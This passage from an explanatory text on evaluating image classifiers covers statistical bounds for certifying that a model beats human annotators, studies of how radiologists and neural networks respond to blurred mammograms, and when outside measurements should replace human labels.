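So far the tester has had a clear original to check against. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) asks what can be concluded when the true labels are unknown and only imperfect human labels are available. It sets an upper limit on the average person's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the human upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average person.

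The method needs two assumptions:

- When one person gives the true label, another person is at least as likely as usual to give it too.
- When the human majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one.

Suppose everyone has the same accuracy, a. By the first assumption, two people are both right on at least a² of the images, and whenever both are right they agree. So a² can't be larger than the rate at which they agree, which gives

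average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two people).

The model can match the majority by being right along with it or by making the same mistake. By the second assumption, when the majority is wrong, the model repeats the mistake no more often than it gives the true label. Therefore

model accuracy ≥ agreement between the model and the majority.

Suppose ten people label 10,000 images. Any two of them agree on 81% of the images, and the model agrees with the majority on 93%. The average person is then right at most √0.81 = 90% of the time, and the model is right at least 93% of the time. The model is therefore more accurate than the average person by at least three percentage points, even though nobody knows the true label of any image.

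If people differ in accuracy, the limit of 90% may be slightly too low. A stricter version also counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves. Ten of the 100 pairings of ten people match a person with themselves, so the average agreement is (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.829. This raises the upper limit to 91.0%, and the model still passes.

The two agreement rates are also only estimates from a sample. Xu, Walder and Xu allow for an error of t_u in the agreement between people and t_l in the model's agreement with the majority. The allowances must be small enough that the model's lower limit stays at or above the human upper limit. With N images, the confidence that the model is better is at least

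1 − exp(−2N t_u²) − exp(−2N t_l²).

In the example, this comes to about 92% with the best choice of allowances. With 1,000 images instead of 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

Xu, Walder and Xu tested the method on pictures of scattered shapes for which a computer had counted the correct answers. Ten people named the most common colour in each of 100 pictures and the most common shape in each of another 100. On average, they were right 83.6% of the time on colour and 54.2% on shape. Both assumptions held, and the method correctly certified the stronger of two models when it used more than four people for colour and more than six for shape.

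Their real-world examples come from language. In one, models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best model agreed with the human labels 91.9% of the time, while the strict upper limit for the average annotator was 90.4%. But beating annotators on a benchmark is a narrow achievement, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that serious flaws in such benchmarks affect comparisons with people.

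The second assumption is riskier for image classifiers, because many of them learn from human labels. If people call every muskrat a beaver and the model learns to do the same, they will agree perfectly on the wrong label. Agreement rates can't reveal this error, so Xu, Walder and Xu recommend collecting a small set of true labels wherever possible. They also prefer more annotators than classes, which is hardly practical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

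The method also can't show that a model beats the majority vote, because the majority might be right every time. And it fails completely on images like the blurred bird, where a model's lead over people is largest. If people guess blindly among 16 categories, two of them agree 6.25% of the time, so the upper limit on human accuracy is √0.0625 = 25%. A model that is always right will also match their random majority only 6.25% of the time, so the lower limit on its accuracy is 6.25%, which is too low to show that it beats people.

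### Blurred mammograms

In breast cancer screening, a biopsy can establish whether a lesion is cancer without relying on anyone's reading of the X-ray, because a laboratory examines tissue from the breast.

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) used 720 breast-screening exams to test whether radiologists and networks rely on the same features. They prepared nine versions of each exam, from unblurred to severely blurred. Ten radiologists each read every exam once, at a random level of blur, and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Five networks judged every exam at all nine levels. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the answers radiologists would have given at the other levels. They then measured how well the answers separated breasts with malignant lesions from the rest.

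| Type of lesion | Radiologists | Networks trained on clear images | Networks trained on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) | Worse with blur | Worse with blur | Slightly less affected |
| Soft tissue lesions (such as masses) | Almost unaffected | Worse with blur | Unaffected |

For soft tissue lesions, the networks trained on clear images relied on fine detail that radiologists didn't need. After training on blurred images, the networks could do without it too. When the researchers combined both types of lesion, radiologists and networks appeared to respond to blur in much the same way.

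Seven radiologists then marked as many as three suspicious regions in each image from 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks used was therefore outside the regions that radiologists found suspicious.

This could be a shortcut like the rulers or a real sign of disease. A biopsy shows whether an answer is right, but not whether the reason for it was good. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, give some reason to take fine detail seriously. They showed 34 expert radiologists mammograms, including normal-looking ones from women who developed cancer two to three years later. Removing coarse patterns from the images, leaving the fine detail, improved performance on these early cases at the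 first and third of four filter strengths, but the second and fourth reduced overall performance. The evidence is tentative because this uneven pattern is hard to explain.

Makino and colleagues compared radiologists and networks with their own performance on unblurred images, rather than with each other, because they couldn't give both groups exactly the same test conditions. Their study therefore shows that the two groups use different features, not that either group is better.

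Even here, the truth depends partly on human judgement. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 were malignant and 356 benign, while the other 1,022 had no biopsy. Doctors normally order a biopsy only when something looks suspicious. If testers count the breasts without a biopsy as healthy, they will mark a model wrong for finding a cancer nobody suspected. Following patients for several years, as in the data that Raat and Evans used, would catch many of these cases.

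### Experts and lay judges

Whether an image is unlabelable depends on who looks at it. A birdwatcher may recognise a goldfinch from a blurred outline that a student could not identify, and lay judgements of mammograms would be close to useless. Before calling an image unlabelable, a tester should ask whether the judges lacked knowledge or whether the image shows too little for anyone to recognise.

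A model that beats the average lay annotator may still be worse than a specialist, so using experts changes what a comparison can prove. But specialists are scarce, and the strict version of Xu, Walder and Xu's limit is loose for small groups. If only three people had labelled the images in the earlier example, with the same 81% agreement, the upper limit would have been 93.5%, and the model's 93% would no longer have exceeded it.

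*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* describes models that predict a patient's race from medical images such as X-rays, although experts know of no visible sign of it. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. Blurring the images or adding noise reduced the models' ability to predict race but didn't eliminate it, and the result also held on data from other sources. Nobody knows how the models do it. The correct answers came from the patients' own reports, and a panel of viewers could not have supplied them.

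The workshop was about removing identifying information from medical images before sharing them. If radiologists had been the oracle, they would have concluded that the images don't reveal race. To test for privacy, the tester has to know what any system could extract from an image, not only what a person could.

### When to use an outside measurement

An outside measurement should replace human judgement when the question is about the world and the measurement is more reliable than the viewers. A DNA test can settle a dog's breed, and a second camera with a clear view can show whether a car was behind the frost. The measurement also has to apply to the moment the image was taken, because a cancer diagnosed three years after a mammogram may not have existed at the time.

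For ordinary blur or noise, the source label serves a similar purpose if people identified the object correctly in the clear photograph. People still have to judge what the picture shows when the perturbation changes its content, as with the pineapple, or when a generated picture has no original.

When a test includes both recognisable and unrecognisable photographs, the tester can score all of them on the source label but report the two groups separately. Suppose people recognise 600 of 1,000 blurred photographs, and two models each get 700 right:

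| Model | Right on the 600 that people recognise | Right on the 400 that people don't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 570 | 130 |
| B | 480 | 220 |

Models A and B are both 70% accurate. Model B recognises more of the photographs that people fail to recognise, but it also fails on 120 that people do recognise, compared with 30 for model A. An engineer who wants a model to replace a human observer would probably choose A, while B might be more useful alongside a human observer.
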